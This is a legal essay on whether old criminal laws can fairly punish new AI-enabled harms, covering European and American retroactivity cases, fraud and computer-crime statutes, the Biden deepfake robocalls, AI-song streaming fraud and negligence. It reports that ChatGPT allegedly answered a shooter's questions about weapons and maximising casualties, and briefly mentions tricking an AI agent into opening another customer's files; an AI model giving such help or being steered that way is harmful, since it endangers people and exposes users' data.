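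The Strasbourg court unanimously rejected the complaints. Article 7 allows judges to clarify criminal liability gradually, from case to case, if the result is "consistent with the essence of the offence and could reasonably be foreseen". Forcing someone to have sex was the essence of rape, and removing a husband's immunity did not change that. The court also found the change foreseeable, because English judges had been making exceptions to the immunity for decades, for example where a court had ordered the couple to live apart. A lawyer following those cases could have advised a husband in 1989 that the rest of the immunity might soon be abolished.

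The court also reasoned that rape is so plainly degrading that convicting the men could not be contrary to the purpose of Article 7. This is the weakest part of the judgment on fair notice, because everyone could see that the acts were wrong, but textbooks still described them as lawful in many circumstances.

A court can also enlarge a crime by accepting less as proof, without changing the meaning of its words. After the attempted coup of July 2016, Turkish courts convicted thousands of people of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. One of them, a teacher named Yüksel Yalçınkaya, was sentenced to more than six years in prison. The decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the authorities linked to the group they blamed for the coup attempt. Turkish law required proof that a defendant had knowingly and willingly joined the organisation and shared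 its aims, but the courts inferred all of this from use of the app.

In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 7 by eleven votes to six. The judges accepted that the offence was clear enough, but objected that the Turkish courts had made guilt almost automatic for anyone who had used the messaging app ByLock. This removed the mental element that the legislature had written into the crime. The ruling matters for AI because logs of who used a tool are easy to collect, and prosecutors may treat them as proof of what the user intended.

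### The American tests

The Ex Post Facto Clauses bind legislatures, so American defendants who object to a judge's expansion of a crime rely on the constitutional right to due process instead. The leading case, *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), arose from a sit-in in March 1960, when two Black students sat down in the restaurant area of a South Carolina drugstore that served only white customers there. Staff asked them to leave, but they stayed. State law punished *entering* another person's land after being forbidden to do so, and nobody had forbidden the students to enter. The state's highest court upheld their convictions by reading the statute to cover people who stay after being told to leave.

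The US Supreme Court reversed the students' convictions. It reasoned that when a court enlarges a crime without warning and applies the new version to past conduct, the effect is the same as that of an ex post facto law. The test is whether the new reading was "unexpected and indefensible" in light of the law before the act. The students easily met this test because the statute was narrow and precise, and no earlier South Carolina decision had suggested the wider reading. The justices added that a precise statute can mislead people more than a vague one, because readers of a vague statute at least know to be careful.

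In *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001), the US Supreme Court gave judges more room. Wilbert Rogers stabbed a man in 1994, and the victim died of complications about fifteen months later. Under an old common-law rule, a killing counted as murder only if the victim died within a year and a day, because doctors once could not tell what had caused a later death. Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule and upheld Rogers's murder conviction. The US Supreme Court approved by five votes to four. It held that the change was neither unexpected nor indefensible, because medical advances had made the rule obsolete, most other states had already dropped it, and no Tennessee court had ever relied on it to decide a murder case.

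Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that the constitution barred Tennessee's legislature from abolishing the rule for a stabbing that had already happened, and he saw no reason why judges should be able to do so. The majority thought the common law could not develop if courts were under the same restriction. Scalia's point seems right from the defendant's side, since the punishment is the same whether a court or a legislature changed the law. But *Rogers* concerned a judge-made rule outside the homicide statute, whereas the South Carolina court had changed the meaning of words the legislature chose.

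### Two refusals in computer cases

In the mid-1980s Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used other people's identification numbers and passwords to enter Prestel, an early online service run by British Telecom, and got into Prince Philip's electronic mailbox. Britain had no offence of hacking, so prosecutors charged them with forgery. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 punished making a false "instrument", and defined instruments to include discs, tapes and other devices on which information is "recorded or stored".

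Prosecutors had to identify the device that the men had falsified. They chose the part of Prestel's computer that held a user's number and password while checking them. A jury convicted, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, calling the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act not designed for them. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld that decision in *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988). The computer had kept the details only for a moment before erasing them, and the Law Lords did not think this amounted to recording or storing. Two years later, Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act, which made unauthorised access a crime.

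English courts were inconsistent about this. In 1991 the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage because he had altered the magnetic particles on a disc, although the disc itself was unharmed. Prosecutors had also charged some hackers with dishonestly using electricity. Arguments about particles or power consumption can fit the wording of an offence without addressing what the hacker did wrong. Parliament replaced the criminal damage theory with computer offences.

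Hong Kong prosecutors applied a computer offence too broadly. The offence, in the Crimes Ordinance, punished anyone who obtained access to a computer with a view to dishonest gain. Because a smartphone is a computer, the section seemed to cover almost any dishonest act that involved one, and prosecutors used it against people who took photographs up women's skirts. In *Secretary for Justice v. Cheng Ka Yee* (2019), prosecutors accused the defendants of using their own phones and a school computer to leak a primary school's admission interview questions.

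The Court of Final Appeal held that the section does not apply when people use their own computers without gaining access to anyone else's. It reasoned that, in ordinary language, people "obtain" access only to something they could not already use. The ruling left Hong Kong prosecutors without their usual charge for secret intimate photography, and in 2021 the legislature created specific offences of voyeurism and of recording and publishing intimate images.

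In both Britain and Hong Kong, the judges' refusal to stretch the old crime led to a better law than stretching it would have. The new offences described the actual wrong, and people could read them before acting. But each legislature took two years to pass them, and anyone who did the same thing in the meantime could escape conviction.

### The case for judge-made crimes

Some judges have claimed a power to go further and punish harmful acts that no statute covers. In *Shaw v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1961), the House of Lords upheld a man's conviction for conspiring to corrupt public morals after he published a directory of prostitutes. Viscount Simonds said the courts had a "residual power" to protect the moral welfare of the state. Lord Reid dissented, writing, "Where Parliament fears to tread it is not for the courts to rush in." A Pennsylvania court had used a similar power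 in *Commonwealth v. Mochan* (1955) against a man who made obscene telephone calls to a woman, then a fairly new form of harassment.

Law professors usually teach these cases as warnings. *Second Thoughts about First Principles* (Hasnas, 2026) defends the older system by comparing it with the criminal statutes that legislatures actually write. Hasnas argues that common-law judges could punish only conduct the community already considered immoral, so people had notice without reading any law. Today the United States has more than 5,000 federal criminal provisions and more than 300,000 regulations that carry criminal penalties, and nobody can know them all. Many of these statutes are so broad that judges still decide what is criminal. For instance, Congress made it a crime to deprive someone of "honest services" and left the courts to work out what the phrase meant.

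Hasnas also thinks judge-made crimes are more democratic than they look. An appeal court can recognise a new crime only after a prosecutor has brought a case and a jury of ordinary citizens has convicted, and the legislature can reverse the decision. He concedes that the old system enforced conventional morality against people like Shaw, and that it will not return. Instead, he proposes requiring proof of moral wrongdoing for every criminal conviction.

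His criticism of modern statutes is persuasive, but it does not establish that judges should create crimes. A country could have fewer and clearer statutes and still forbid judges to add to them. The first defendant convicted of a judge-made crime is also always punished retroactively, whereas a legislature can avoid this by applying a new offence only to later conduct. And shared morality can give people notice only if they agree about the conduct. Such agreement was plausible for theft and assault, but it is much less plausible for training a model on a dead singer's recordings, which some people regard as a tribute and others as robbery.

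*Shaw* also supports Hasnas less than he suggests. He writes that Shaw had broken no criminal statute, but the jury also convicted Shaw of two statutory offences, living on the earnings of prostitution and publishing an obscene article. The courts could have punished him without the residual power. In 1972 the House of Lords disclaimed any power to create new crimes, although it left the offence in *Shaw* in place.

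### A cloned voice under an old statute

Suppose a statute from 1950 punishes anyone who "falsely represents himself to be another person" in order to cause harm. Two people, a caller and a poster, use the same software to clone a head teacher's voice. The caller telephones the school office, speaks in the cloned voice and orders the secretary to cancel an exam. The poster generates a recording in which the head teacher seems to insult parents, and puts it online anonymously.

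The caller is guilty under any of the tests because she pretended to be the head teacher. A talented mimic could have done the same in 1950, and it makes no difference that a machine produced the voice.

The man who posted the recording never represented himself to be anyone else. He made it seem that the head teacher had said something, which may hurt the head teacher more than the telephone call did. A German court would probably acquit him, because no ordinary reading of "represents himself" covers publishing a recording of someone else. A court that followed the Dutch approach might convict him on the ground that the offence protects control over one's own identity. That would go further than the Dutch judges did in 1921, because they only had to widen the word "good", while this court would have to ignore the word "himself".

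Under the European test, the outcome would depend largely on earlier cases. If courts had already convicted people for sending forged letters in another person's name, a lawyer could have warned the poster that they might also convict for a forged recording, and misuse of identity would look like the essence of the offence. Without such cases, his conviction would probably violate Article 7. An American court would compare him with the students in *Bouie*. The statute in his case is narrow and precise, and extending it to recordings of other people is much like extending a ban on "entering" to cover "remaining".

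*Rogers* would matter more for the caller. Suppose a court had held in 1955 that an impersonator must appear in person, and most other states had since abandoned that requirement because people do so much business by telephone. A court could drop the requirement in her case. It could not use the same reasoning to remove "himself" from the statute in the poster's case, because the legislature put the word there.

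A prosecutor who gave up on impersonation might look for a general computer offence. If the offence were worded like the Hong Kong section, the charge would fail under *Cheng Ka Yee* if the poster had made the recording on his own laptop. In Europe, even the caller would have a defence under *Yalçınkaya* if the trial court inferred her intent to cause harm solely from her account with the voice-cloning service. Many people use such services to narrate videos or to replace a voice lost to illness.

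## Can broad crimes such as fraud cover new AI harms?

The man who posted the fake recording of the head teacher would probably go free because the 1950 statute punishes one method of causing harm, pretending to be someone else. Legislators can also write a *general-purpose statute*, which forbids a broad kind of wrong, leaves the method open and names no technology. Murder, for example, is an unlawful killing with the necessary intent, whether the killer uses an axe or a drone. Fraud is, roughly, dishonestly deceiving people to get their money or property.

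Courts can apply a broad fraud statute to a new technology without making retroactive law. Suppose a man uses AI to clone a woman's voice in 2026, telephones her father in another state and begs for bail money. In the United States he commits wire fraud, which Congress made a crime in 1952. The jury has to decide whether he lied to get money, just as it would if he had imitated the voice himself. The court doesn't have to widen the meaning of "defraud", and the caller would have little basis for claiming that he had no warning.

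Some broad statutes still assume that the crime is committed in a particular way. Fraud in German law requires misleading a person, so tricking a computer does not qualify, and in 1986 the legislature had to add a separate offence of computer fraud. England's Fraud Act 2006 avoids this problem by covering false statements submitted to a machine. The difference will matter more as companies let AI agents approve payments and insurance claims.

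### Why fraud law is open-ended

Fraud law easily covers cloning a voice to get bail money because the caller tells a plain lie. *Novel Criminal Fraud* (2006), by the legal scholar Samuel Buell, focuses on schemes that nobody has yet classified as fraud. Buell argues that fraud law is deliberately open-ended. Fraudsters arrange their conduct around the rules, so a detailed list of forbidden schemes would mainly tell them what to avoid. American fraud statutes therefore amount to little more than the command "Do not defraud", and courts work out what it means case by case.

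The difficult cases usually involve silence. If sellers in a market customarily disclose a certain defect, a seller who doesn't mention it deceives the buyer without making a false statement. Whether this is fraud depends on what people in that market expect of each other, and those expectations change.

Buell's main example is a chief executive whose company lets her borrow up to $5 million at a time. The board once lets her repay a loan in stock options instead of cash, and the company's lawyers find no rule against it. Three years later the share price collapses. Over six months she borrows $5 million twenty times and repays each loan in options, in effect selling the company $100 million of its own failing stock. No rule requires her to report these sales, so neither the directors nor the shareholders learn of them, and the company goes bankrupt.

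The statutes do not settle whether she defrauded the shareholders, and there is probably no precedent, because she is unlikely to have chosen a method that a court had already condemned. Buell considers several ways to decide the case. Courts could refuse to call anything fraud unless the law had already described it, but then fraud law would never cover new schemes. They could acquit anyone who did not know that the conduct was criminal, but this would have the same effect, since the inventor of a new scheme can always claim not to have known. Or prosecutors and judges could punish whatever they think ought to be fraud, which Buell rejects as retroactive lawmaking.

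Buell finds a better answer in a test that courts often use already, which is whether the defendant knew at the time that other people would consider the conduct wrong. Judges call this "consciousness of wrongdoing". The usual evidence is concealment, and English judges treated secrecy as a sign of fraud as early as *Twyne's Case* in 1601. If the chief executive had merely used the loans, Buell would worry that prosecutors were looking for a scapegoat after a bankruptcy. But if she had also told the bookkeepers not to discuss her transactions with anyone, most people would conclude that she knew she was doing wrong.

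Buell thinks it is justified to punish someone who deceives others in a new way, knowing that they would condemn it, because that person is as blameworthy as someone who deliberately commits a fraud that the law has already described.

### Does a guilty conscience amount to fair notice?

Suppose a company sells an AI shopping assistant that recommends whichever product pays the company the highest commission. The company does not mention the commissions, and users assume the advice is neutral. When a journalist asks how the assistant ranks products, the company says it considers only quality and price. Managers also tell staff to keep the word "commission" out of written messages.

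On Buell's account, the false answer and the instruction to staff are strong evidence of fraud. They also partly answer the notice objection. The ban on fraud was in force before the company launched the assistant, and everyone knows that deceiving customers for money can be a crime. The evidence also concerns what the managers believed when they acted, so a jury does not have to judge them by norms that developed between the launch and the trial.

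But a defendant, like the company in the March example, can know that people would object to an act without knowing that it is a crime. Buell can reply that the law has never excused fraudsters for misunderstanding the law, and that his test applies only where there is deception that causes or threatens harm. Without that requirement, the test would resemble the Danzig decrees, because a court could punish any act that the defendant expected the public to condemn.

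The test can also give the wrong answer. Buell concedes that people hide things for innocent reasons and that a callous person may harm others without feeling any need to hide it. AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their training data and methods secret. If the company had hidden its ranking formula only to stop rivals from copying it, the secrecy would be weak evidence of guilt. The test is less reliable for new products such as AI shopping assistants, because users and companies may not yet agree on what an assistant ought to disclose. The managers' fear of exposure shows what they thought the public expected, and they could be wrong about that.

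Buell's test therefore reasonably answers the complaint of unfair surprise, at least in cases of deliberate deception. It does less to limit arbitrary power, because a prosecutor still chooses which of many secretive companies to charge. Buell calls the method imperfect.

### Laws too vague to enforce

In the United States, the vagueness doctrine, which follows from the constitutional right to due process, limits how broad a crime can be. Courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can decide for themselves whom to punish. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down the Florida city's vagrancy ordinance, which covered "rogues and vagabonds" and people who strolled about without a lawful purpose. Police had used it to arrest two Black men and two white women who were driving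 to a nightclub together.

Fraud statutes have survived vagueness challenges, partly because prosecutors must prove intent to defraud. A person who sets out to cheat someone has less reason to complain that the law was unclear.

The European Court of Human Rights can find that a conviction under a vaguely worded offence violates Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It did so in *Liivik v. Estonia* (2009), where Estonian courts had convicted the head of the privatisation agency of causing "significant damage" by misusing his position. The damage consisted largely of a risk to state property and moral harm to the state, and the European Court held that he could not have foreseen such a broad interpretation.

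### How the US Supreme Court narrowed fraud

American judges more often keep a broad statute but narrow its meaning. For decades, federal courts had allowed prosecutors to charge corrupt officials with defrauding citizens of their right to honest government, even if the citizens lost no money. The Supreme Court ended this in *McNally v. United States* (1987), a case about Kentucky officials who had steered insurance commissions to a company they controlled. The Court held that the mail fraud statute protects only property, and said Congress would have to write a clearer law if it wanted to protect more than that.

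Congress responded the next year with the honest-services statute that Hasnas criticises. Prosecutors later used it against Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, arguing that he had misled shareholders about its finances. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010) the Supreme Court limited the statute to bribes and kickbacks, which Skilling had not taken, because a wider reading would have raised serious doubts about whether it was too vague. Prosecutors could still have considered this statute for Buell's imaginary chief executive when he wrote in 2006, but after *Skilling* they would have to rely on other laws, such as securities fraud.

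In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected another theory of fraud. A builder in Buffalo had helped rig the selection process for a development contract worth about $750 million. Prosecutors argued that he had deprived the organisation awarding the contract of information it needed to decide how to spend its money. The justices unanimously held that such information is not property, so withholding it is not fraud in itself.

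These rulings matter because many of the AI deceptions that worry people do not take anyone's property. If a developer hides dangerous test results from the public, *Ciminelli* makes it hard to argue that the hidden information was property taken from the public. The developer might still commit another offence by lying to investors or a federal agency.

The court has narrowed fraud in some cases, but in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) it upheld the convictions of contractors who had won painting work in Philadelphia by lying about using a disadvantaged business as a supplier. The contractors argued that the customer had received the work it paid for. The court held that obtaining money through an important lie is fraud even if the defendant did not intend to cause the victim a financial loss. A company that wins a contract by falsely claiming to have run safety tests on its AI system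 could therefore commit fraud even if the system works well.

### Computer crime after *Van Buren*

The main federal computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or who "exceed authorized access". Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was allowed to use a licence plate database, but he broke his department's rules by looking up a plate for a man who had offered him money. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. The government's reading would have covered a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as checking sports results on a work computer against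 an employer's policy.

The ruling resembles the Hong Kong ruling on people who used their own phones, and it leaves much AI misuse outside the offence. A customer who persuades a chatbot to write a threatening letter, against the provider's terms of service, is probably only misusing access that the provider granted. The defence is much weaker for a customer who tricks an AI agent into opening another customer's files, because those files were off limits.

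### The Biden robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a recorded phone call in a voice like President Biden's. The message used the catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey" and told Democrats to save their vote for November. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a political organiser who supported a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot.

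Steven Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer had worked for the campaign of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. The campaign denied involvement.

New Hampshire had no deepfake offence when Kramer's robocalls went out. The one that prosecutors later used against the motorcycle rider Jaxen Cole took effect almost a year after the calls. Prosecutors charged Kramer under two existing election laws, whose wording appears in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). The first, a general-purpose statute, makes it a felony to knowingly try to deter someone from voting on "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or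 information". The second is narrower and applies to anyone who places a telephone call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office".

Prosecutors first brought one count under each law for each of thirteen voters who had received the message. Eleven counts of each offence went to trial. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanour up to one.

Kramer admitted organising the calls and testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI in politics because he was worried about the lack of regulation. His lawyers also disputed the elements of both offences, as Ramer reported. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar, so they argued that the January vote was an unsanctioned straw poll to which the voter suppression law did not apply. On the impersonation charges, they pointed out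 that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary. Biden still won the primary through write-in votes.

In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Juries give no reasons, so nobody can be sure which of the defence's arguments persuaded them, but none depended on the voice being synthetic. The defence would have been much the same if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that old election law cannot cover AI. It does show a risk of applying an old offence to a new harm, because the defendant can dispute every condition of the offence, including those that have little to do with what he did wrong.

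In September 2024, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. The Act forbids sending misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Kramer broke it by disguising the number, so it would have applied even if the message had been in his own voice.

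The fine rested on the caller ID law, though many accounts connect it with a separate ruling on AI voices. On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the calls, the commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". If the fine had depended on that ruling, Kramer could have complained that the commission settled the meaning of the law after he acted. He had no such complaint under the caller ID law, and even under the 1991 Act his complaint would have been weak, because his message was also prerecorded.

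Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the messages, settled separately for $1 million.

### The man with ten thousand listeners

Federal prosecutors in New York had more success with a fraud charge against Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina. Streaming services pay royalties according to how often people play a song. From 2017 to 2024, Smith used thousands of fake accounts to play songs he owned, most of them made with AI (Cowen, 2026, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*). He ran as many as 10,000 accounts at once (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). He collected more than $8 million from the pool that the services divide among musicians.

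AI made the scheme more practical by generating hundreds of thousands of songs, far more than Smith could have recorded himself. A billion plays of one unknown song would attract attention, but the same number spread over that many songs might not. Making and uploading the songs was legal. The fraud was presenting automated plays as the choices of real listeners, which he could have done on a smaller scale with his own recordings.

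The case also fits Buell's account. The 2024 indictment quoted messages in which Smith discussed needing huge numbers of songs to get around the services' anti-fraud measures. A music distributor flagged his streams as abuse in March 2018 and later threatened to remove his releases, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Smith called the accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy" and carried on for six years. Even if he was unsure of the rules at first, he could not claim to be after that warning.

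Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). The department described the case as the first criminal case of its kind. Because Smith pleaded guilty, no appeal court had to rule on whether bot plays are fraud, but the fraud theory looks legally sound because he obtained money by deception, and money is property even on the narrow view in *Ciminelli*.

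Kramer did not take money from the voters he tried to deceive, so federal fraud law was a poor fit after *McNally*. State prosecutors had to rely on election offences, which have their own conditions.

### Can prosecutors charge the developer?

Smith and Kramer both used AI for their own purposes. It is much harder to convict a company whose AI system helped a customer commit a crime.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. According to Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, the student accused of the shooting had asked ChatGPT which weapon and ammunition to use, and when and where he could cause the most casualties. The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) reports that the chatbot answered. A year after the shooting, Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

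Uthmeier could open a criminal investigation into OpenAI without a new offence. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* explains that under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. He said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. His office demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten violence, its rules for reporting crimes to the police, and lists of managers and employees. OpenAI denied responsibility. Schneider's *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (2026) quotes a spokeswoman who said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged illegal activity.

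Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out intent, the hardest part of the case. A human adviser who answered the student's questions would normally be an accomplice only if they meant to help with the shooting. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability for generative AI, explains that American law generally requires a deliberate act to further the crime, with the purpose of seeing it succeed, and that knowing some customers are criminals is not enough.

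The guide compares two prosecutions of companies. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising website, helped people advertise prostitution. Staff edited the adverts to remove explicit language and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's own checks. Two managers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. The delivery company FedEx carried drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, according to the indictment, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

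On the public evidence, OpenAI looks more like FedEx. It offers ChatGPT to everyone and did not design it for people planning murders. Evidence that an employee had read the conversation and ignored it would make the company look worse, but it would show indifference rather than a wish to help. A prosecutor might do better with a charge based on recklessness. Matthew Tokson, a law professor quoted in Talk Android's *Could AI creators finally face criminal charges*, thinks a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company knew of the danger and did not take it seriously enough.

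Uthmeier later widened the investigation to include the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. It was still open in September 2026, and no charges against OpenAI had become public by early December. Meanwhile, he has asked for a new law, which could not apply to the 2025 shooting. It would make a company criminally liable if an AI product it controls takes part in a crime, with penalties including fines and suspension of its business in the state, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that nobody had drafted the bill when Uthmeier announced the proposal.

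The request suggests some doubt about whether existing law is enough. But Florida's difficulty is establishing culpability, since prosecutors seem to lack a person at OpenAI who intended the killings. Retroactivity is not the obstacle, because murder and complicity were crimes long before ChatGPT existed.

French prosecutors are also relying on complicity. In January 2025 they began investigating X, Elon Musk's social media platform, where users can talk to the chatbot Grok. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and spreading sexual images of children, spreading sexual deepfakes and denying crimes against humanity, according to Euronews (2026). Musk did not appear when summoned. By May 2026 prosecutors were seeking charges against him and X, Newsday reported. The case differs from Florida's because X also published the disputed material, so prosecutors do not have to connect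 a private conversation with somebody else's later crime. But they may have trouble getting evidence from abroad. The US Justice Department told them it would not help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026).

### The price of breadth

A broad crime gives prosecutors more choice about whom to charge. Uthmeier was standing for election in the year he announced his investigation of one of the world's best-known companies. That does not make the investigation improper, but voters reward officials for pursuing unpopular targets, and a loosely defined offence makes that easier. Heavy maximum sentences, such as twenty years for wire fraud, add to the problem by giving defendants a strong reason to plead guilty instead of asking a court whether the statute covers what they did.

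Broad crimes can also discourage useful work. Before *Van Buren*, researchers wanted to create fake profiles on recruitment websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. Because the sites' terms prohibited fake profiles, the researchers feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They sued in 2016 and waited until 2020 for a federal judge to rule, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, that breaking such terms was not a crime under the Act. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy reduces the risk, but a later administration can withdraw it.

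Both problems are much smaller when the offence requires deliberate deception for gain. Smith's conviction gives honest musicians no reason to stop using AI, because they can easily avoid paying bots to listen. Far greater problems would arise if complicity no longer required purpose. Any developer of a widely used chatbot can predict that some customers will misuse it, so if that knowledge were enough for guilt, a company would have to withdraw the product to be sure of obeying the law.

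## Can negligence punish a harm that no law named?

A prosecutor who cannot prove that a company meant to help a criminal may still be able to prove that it was careless. Carelessness is enough to convict for a few serious crimes, most of which involve death or injury. Examples are gross negligence manslaughter in England and negligent homicide in many American states.

Like broad fraud statutes, these crimes are defined without reference to any particular technology, so courts can usually apply them to a new machine without making retroactive law. The law sets out in advance the result, death, and the duty to take reasonable care not to cause it. In 1807 an English judge explained the crime to a jury after a man who practised midwifery had misread a woman's symptoms and fatally injured her. In the 1990s, without any new law about breathing tubes, the House of Lords upheld the conviction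 of an anaesthetist who had failed to notice that his patient's tube had come loose.

However, "reasonable care" is a standard, so nobody knows exactly what it requires of the makers of a new product until courts have decided some cases.

### How careless must a person be?

Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would take in the same position. A driver who drifts out of her lane while tuning the radio is negligent even if she never thought about the danger. She may have to pay compensation in a civil case, but ordinary negligence is not enough for a manslaughter conviction in England.

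Gross negligence is a far worse failure to meet the same standard, such as driving at night without headlights. Recklessness depends on what the defendant was thinking. A driver is reckless if he knows his brakes are failing and drives onto the motorway anyway. American states often draw a similar line, treating criminal negligence as a gross failure to notice a serious risk and recklessness as a conscious decision to ignore one.

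In practice the categories overlap, because carelessness looks worse in someone who knew of the danger. In *R v Prentice* (1993) the Court of Appeal listed states of mind that could support a finding of gross negligence, as The Independent (1993) reported. They included serious inattention to an obvious danger, foreseeing a danger and deciding to run the risk, and recognising a risk but trying to avoid it extremely badly. The last could fit a developer who finds a dangerous fault in an AI system and releases the system with a poor fix. Later courts have not treated the list as complete.

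### The doctors' appeal

In June 2000 Sean Phillips, a healthy 31-year-old, had a routine operation on a knee tendon at Southampton General Hospital. The wound became infected. His temperature and pulse rose, his blood pressure fell, and nurses raised concerns with the two junior doctors looking after him. Blood test results that pointed to infection and kidney damage were on the hospital computer by Saturday evening, but nobody looked at them until late on Sunday. Phillips died two days later. A jury convicted both doctors, Amit Misra and Rajeev Srivastava, of gross negligence manslaughter, and they received suspended prison sentences.

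On appeal, their lawyers argued that the crime was too uncertain to satisfy Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Judges tell jurors in these cases to decide whether the negligence was bad enough to be criminal. The lawyers said this was circular, because jurors had to decide whether something was a crime by asking whether it was a crime. They also said a defendant could not know the answer beforehand.

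In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that jurors do not define the offence for themselves, though it agreed that this argument would be "compelling" if they did. The jury decides, as a question of fact, whether the negligence was gross, and if it was, the law makes it a crime. Judges mention criminality only to warn jurors that carelessness that leads to compensation is not enough for a conviction. The court also distinguished uncertainty about what a crime consists of from uncertainty about how a jury will see the facts. Jurors regularly decide whether someone acted dishonestly or used reasonable force in self-defence, and no lawyer can predict every verdict. But a lawyer could have told the doctors that grossly negligent treatment is manslaughter if it exposes a patient to a risk of death and the patient dies as a result.

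The defence also argued that such a serious crime should require recklessness. The judges replied that gross negligence is blameworthy enough in itself.

The ruling is convincing about the definition of the crime, but it does not help anyone know in advance when negligence becomes gross. This was a minor difficulty for the doctors, because medicine has settled standards. One expert testified that he would have considered failing a third-year medical student who did not recognise the infection. Jurors in a case about a new AI product may have no such standards to apply. The German criminal law scholar Tatjana Hörnle, in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, explains that a court would first need to know what the manufacturer or programmer could have done better, and then decide how much caution society can demand from people who introduce useful inventions.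 She thinks general crimes against life and property give robot makers too little guidance about this.

### Was the harm foreseeable?

The legality principle concerns *foreseeability of the law*, or whether a person could have known that the act was punishable. Negligence also requires *foreseeability of the harm*, meaning that a reasonable person would have expected that kind of harm. A developer cannot plausibly claim not to know that carelessly killing someone is a crime, but may have a good defence that no reasonable person would have expected the AI system to kill anyone. A court can therefore acquit the developer even when existing law covers harm caused by the new technology.

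Much depends on how precisely a defendant must have been able to foresee the harm. Phillips died of toxic shock syndrome, which is so rare that failing to diagnose it might not have been negligent. The prosecution instead blamed the doctors for not noticing that he was seriously ill. Similarly, a developer should not escape liability merely because nobody could have predicted the exact series of errors inside an AI system. But it can't be enough that the developer could foresee the system hurting someone somehow, because that is true of almost any product.

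The judges in the English case *Misra* held that the risk must be one of death, and that a risk of serious injury is not enough. The risk must also be obvious, which excludes a danger that "might become apparent on further investigation", according to a summary by the London barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2020).

In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed an optometrist's manslaughter conviction because of this requirement. She had not properly examined the back of a child's eyes, and so missed signs of a build-up of fluid in the brain that later killed the child. According to 2 Hare Court (2017), the poor examination did not create an obvious risk of death because the child had shown no symptoms such as headaches or nausea. The court's wider reason, the Law Gazette reports, was that judges may not count what a defendant would have known if she had done her duty. The court described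 the test as "objective and prospective" (*Rose v Regina*).

Under this ruling, a developer who never tests an AI system may be safer from a manslaughter charge than one who tests it and finds a danger. That result is uncomfortable, but the court reasoned that otherwise a jury could convict people of manslaughter for failing to find a danger that gave no sign of being there. The ruling gives less protection to a developer who skips the tests after seeing warning signs.

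### The negligence dilemma

People who release a learning AI system know that it will sometimes go wrong, but often cannot know how. *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems* (Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez, 2024), written for the Council of Europe, calls this the "negligence dilemma". If unpredictability is an excuse, nobody is liable, because the system acted on its own. If people should have foreseen every possible malfunction, everyone who worked on the system is liable for whatever it does, even if they were careful.

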